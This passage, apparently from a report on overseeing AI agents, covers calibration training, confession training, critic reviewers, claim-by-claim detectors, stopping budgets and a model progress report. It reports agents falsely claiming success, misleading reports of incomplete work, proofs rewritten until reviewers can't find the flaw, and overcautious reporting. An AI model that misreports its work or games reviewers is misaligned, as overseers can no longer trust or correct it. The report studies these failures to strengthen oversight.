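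They trained one model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, and another on mathematics problems. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table compares the two models' calibration error with that of models rewarded only for correct answers.

| Training questions | Test questions | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and calibration |
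|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Same kind | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Other kinds | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Other kinds | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on the same kind of question fell by less than one percentage point. On other kinds, training roughly halved the error, but it remained large. An agent that learned calibration on competition theorems could therefore still be badly calibrated on open conjectures, so an overseer should recheck its forecasts there.

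Training reduced error much more than instructions did. Asking the ordinary HotpotQA model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped that reasoning.

### Credit for admitting failure

OpenAI trained models to confess their shortcomings separately from the main answer. If developers also score the confession separately, an agent can admit that it left files unread without lowering the score for its answer. The scorer still has to know whether the confession is true. A transcript shows whether an agent skipped 60 files, but it doesn't show whether the agent is right that it got no closer to a proof since the day before.

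*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so in theory it could make that work worse. The paper instead trains an honest reviewer in a small set of additional weights, which developers switch off while the main model is working. This training can't make the main model's work worse, but it doesn't make the model's own reports more honest either.

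According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI also reported that training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure reduced false claims by its o3 model. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. This doesn't show that the training failed, because nobody tested the same models without it. The file reviews, unlike the training tasks, were also possible to finish. A model that learns to admit it couldn't do a task may not learn to admit that it skipped work it could have done.

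Rewarding admissions can make agents too cautious. Yang and colleagues, who checked coding agents' reports against their logs, warn that an agent can avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing. They propose, but haven't tested, holding the work fixed and scoring three reports of it, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three would get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one would get full marks for reporting. In a bug hunt, "I checked 240 of 300 files and found nothing" would score higher than either "the code is clean" or "I can't be sure of anything".

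### Blocking a "finished" mark

A system can also stop an agent from declaring success on its own. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this for mathematical research. A coordinating agent divides a project into lines of work and assigns each to another agent, which can call on helpers to write code, search the literature or attempt proofs.

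A helper can't mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts both the code and the expected answers in the tests. Several AI reviewers, who can check references and rerun code, must all approve a written report. If the report can't pass, the system marks that line of work as unfinished and shows the user a warning. It also keeps the failed attempt so that people and agents can build on it later.

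The topologist Marc Lackenby worked with AI agents on Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. One agent wrote a proof, a reviewer found a flaw, and the system labelled the proof incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, thought the strategy was clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The corrected argument settled the problem. The draft with its exact flaw marked helped him more than a report of "nearly proved" would have, even though that report would have been accurate in hindsight.

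On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. Epoch AI ran the test without showing the problems to the developers. The system also had more computing power, different tools and unlimited calls to the model, and nobody tested it without the blocks, so the result can't show how much the blocks contributed. The benchmark didn't test whether the system reported failure honestly. In this mode, the coordinator had to give a final answer when its time ran out, even if it had nothing convincing.

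Zheng and colleagues describe two ways the reviews fail. Sometimes an agent can't repair a flawed argument but keeps rewriting it until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw. They call this relatively rare, but a proof approved this way can also be hard for people to check. At other times the author and reviewers never agree, and the repeated revisions drift further from sound mathematics. Early users learned to recognise these loops and to trust the output less. An overseer should ask how many rounds of review a proof went through, because a later version may be harder to fault without being more correct.

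### Reviewers who don't see the agent's account

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of check, using seven models on programming tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some runs, the system refused the agent's first attempt to finish and told it to check its own work. In others, a separate model, the critic, examined the work in a fresh session and sent its findings back to the agent.

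Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish, so that it looked over its own work again, raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points and raised costs by up to 76%. Using a separate critic raised the share by 5.9 to 9.5 points and costs by 13% to 25%.

There are good reasons to hide the agent's summary from a reviewer. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave language models records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. These judges gave considerably higher completion scores to conversations containing phrases such as "successfully updated", whether or not the update had happened. But removing the agent's last message didn't solve the problem. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the judge had the official success criteria.

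Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the agent's changes and gave others the full record of its work as well. Some critics considered the agent's claims when choosing what to check, while others worked from the task's requirements. The table shows the average gain in tasks solved, in percentage points.

| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
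| Changes only | Task and agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Changes only | Task alone | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Changes and full record | Task and agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Changes and full record | Task alone | 9.5 | 3.9 |

Ignoring the agent's claims helped in three of the four comparisons and hurt in the fourth. Hiding the full record hurt on Terminal-Bench and had no consistent effect on SWE-bench. These results are averages, and models differed widely. With a critic that saw only the changes and worked from the task alone, gains on SWE-bench ranged from zero to 17.2 points. The experiment measured whether agents finished more tasks, not whether their reports became more accurate, so it supports withholding the summary only indirectly.

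*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes between a reviewer that hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work and one that runs on a different model. An overseer can arrange either without the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which the reviewer starts from the acceptance criteria and the files, and is told to test every claim. It warns that such a reviewer can still repeat the assumptions of whoever did the work. The workflow is one practitioner's design, not an experiment.

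These designs suit finished code better than an unfinished search. A critic can examine a patch without reading the agent's account of it, but a search that has found nothing produces no patch, so the reviewer needs the transcript, which is full of the agent's opinions. It would be sensible to give the reviewer the tool calls, their results and any files, without the agent's comments. The adversarial reviewers in the coding experiments sometimes found real faults in a patch, but a reviewer told to look for faults in a search that found nothing may report only the lack of results.

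Advani found the largest difference where someone other than the agent could see the result. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the difference.

### Checking claims one at a time

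An overseer can have a program check each claim in a report instead of judging the report as a whole. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a coding agent's report and compare each one with the record. The instructions tell the model to look for errors that agents often make, such as attributing a test result to the wrong version of a program. The researchers compared this detector with the same model given a simpler instruction to find any unfaithful claims.

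| | Simple instruction | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfaithful claims it caught | 60% | 87% |
| Share of its alarms that were right | 79% | 91% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. The detector flagged this claim, which the simpler check had missed. The detector could also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a particular file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

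About 80% of the claims in these reports were accurate, compared with 97% of the claims that the detector let through. Each report contained about six claims, so if errors were independent, a report whose six claims all passed would still have an 18% chance of containing a false one. The researchers measured accuracy against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share some of the detector's mistakes. If developers used the detector to reward agents in training, the agents might learn to write false claims that it misses.

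Other tools leave more of the evidence for a person to inspect. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) connects each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, and illustrates this with examples. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) goes further by running checks itself and returning the evidence, along with anything it couldn't resolve. On 445 runs from Terminal-Bench, it judged success more accurately than the best method that gave only a score. In one case, it produced a counterexample to a program the benchmark had accepted as correct.

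None of these checks will reveal an omission unless the overseer knows what the report should contain, and *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that finding omissions requires a list fixed beforehand. In a bug hunt, the overseer can record the 300 file names before the agent starts and compare the log with that list. In a literature search, the overseer can list the databases and some initial queries in advance, but not the useful queries the agent will think of along the way.

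### Deciding when to stop

An overseer can make some decisions without relying on the agent's reports. The simplest is to fix a budget before the search starts. DeepMind's system for mathematicians had 24 hours per problem in internal tests and 48 hours on FrontierMath. Most attempts finished well before the limit, but on hard problems the system sometimes kept going when it couldn't produce a clean solution. A fixed budget limits how long such a search can run and sets a time by which any forecast of its outcome can be checked. Developers use fixed budgets routinely, but these tests didn't compare them with other stopping rules.

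A fixed budget can still be badly chosen, but base rates can help set it. Suppose an overseer values a proof at $2,000 and the search resembles the 68 benchmark attempts on Erdős conjectures, of which none had succeeded at $200 and two succeeded before $300. At the $200 mark, spending another $100 gives about a 3% chance of a proof, worth about $60, so the overseer should stop. If the agent reports a 60% chance, the same $100 appears to be worth $1,200. The base rate is only a rough guide because, with so few successes, the true chance could be as high as 10%, which would make the next $100 worth spending.

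The closest test of this idea is the Lean experiment, which counted failures to decide when to give up on a lemma and modestly reduced the computation used. It included only problems with known proofs. For open problems, stopping by base rate and the soft deadlines from contract theory are still proposals.

Under either rule, the overseer can still extend or shorten a budget based on an agent's forecasts if its past forecasts have separated successes from failures better than the base rate could. An agent with no such record should get the standard budget, however confident it sounds.

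### Rewriting "about 80% done"

Suppose an agent has 100 hours and $500 to prove a conjecture in Lean. After 60 hours it reports that it is "about 80% done, the key lemma is nearly proved". The 80% comes from having proved eight of the ten lemmas in its plan. The ninth, the key lemma, is missing one case, and the agent hasn't started the tenth.

Yang and colleagues propose that a report should give, for each claim, the version of the work it concerns, the conditions of any check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. They haven't tested whether this helps readers. However, separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action nearly eliminated false claims of success in the experiment with failed tool calls. The invented report below follows both ideas.

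| | The agent's report | What the overseer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "I have not proved the conjecture." | All of it, since no complete proof has passed the checker. |
| Effort | "I have used 60 of 100 hours and $300 of $500. I made 41 attempts at the missing case of lemma 9." | The hours and dollars from the meter, and the attempts from the transcript. An expert has to judge how much the attempts differ. |
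| Checkable results | "The attached file proves lemmas 1 to 8 and derives the conjecture from all ten. Lemma 9 still has a 'sorry' where *n* is odd. I have not started lemma 10." | All of it, by running Lean. An expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. |
| Coverage | "I tested lemma 9 for every *n* up to 10,000 and found no counterexample. I ran 14 literature searches, which returned 180 papers, and opened 52. I can't say what share of possible proofs I have tried." | The test, by running it again, and the counts, from the log. The log can't show that the agent read the papers carefully or chose the right search terms. |
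| Ruled out | "The induction I planned can't work, because it needs a stronger statement that is false at *n* = 13. The file contains a proof of this." | All of it, for that form of induction. |
| Tried without success | "Eighteen attempts with generating functions failed. I can't show that the method must fail." | That the attempts took place and failed, but not whether a nineteenth would succeed. |
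| Forecast | "On 5 December 2026, at hour 60, I give an 8% chance that a complete proof will pass comparator by hour 100. I give lemma 9 a 10% chance, and lemma 10 an 80% chance if I prove lemma 9. Of my 50 earlier searches that reached hour 60 without a proof, 4 succeeded by hour 100." | The arithmetic, and the record of earlier searches if the overseer kept it. The overseer can score the forecast at hour 100, but one result won't show whether 8% was right. |

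The new report keeps the good news from the old one that eight lemmas are proved and one case of the ninth is missing. It also mentions the tenth lemma, which "nearly proved" left out. The forecast is the weakest part, because four successes in 50 searches are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2% to 19%, and the earlier conjectures may have been easier than this one.

The overseer can still use the estimated 8% chance of success to decide what to do with the remaining $200. Spending all of it makes sense only if a proof is worth more than $2,500. An overseer who had read "about 80% done" as an 80% chance of success would have set that threshold at $250.
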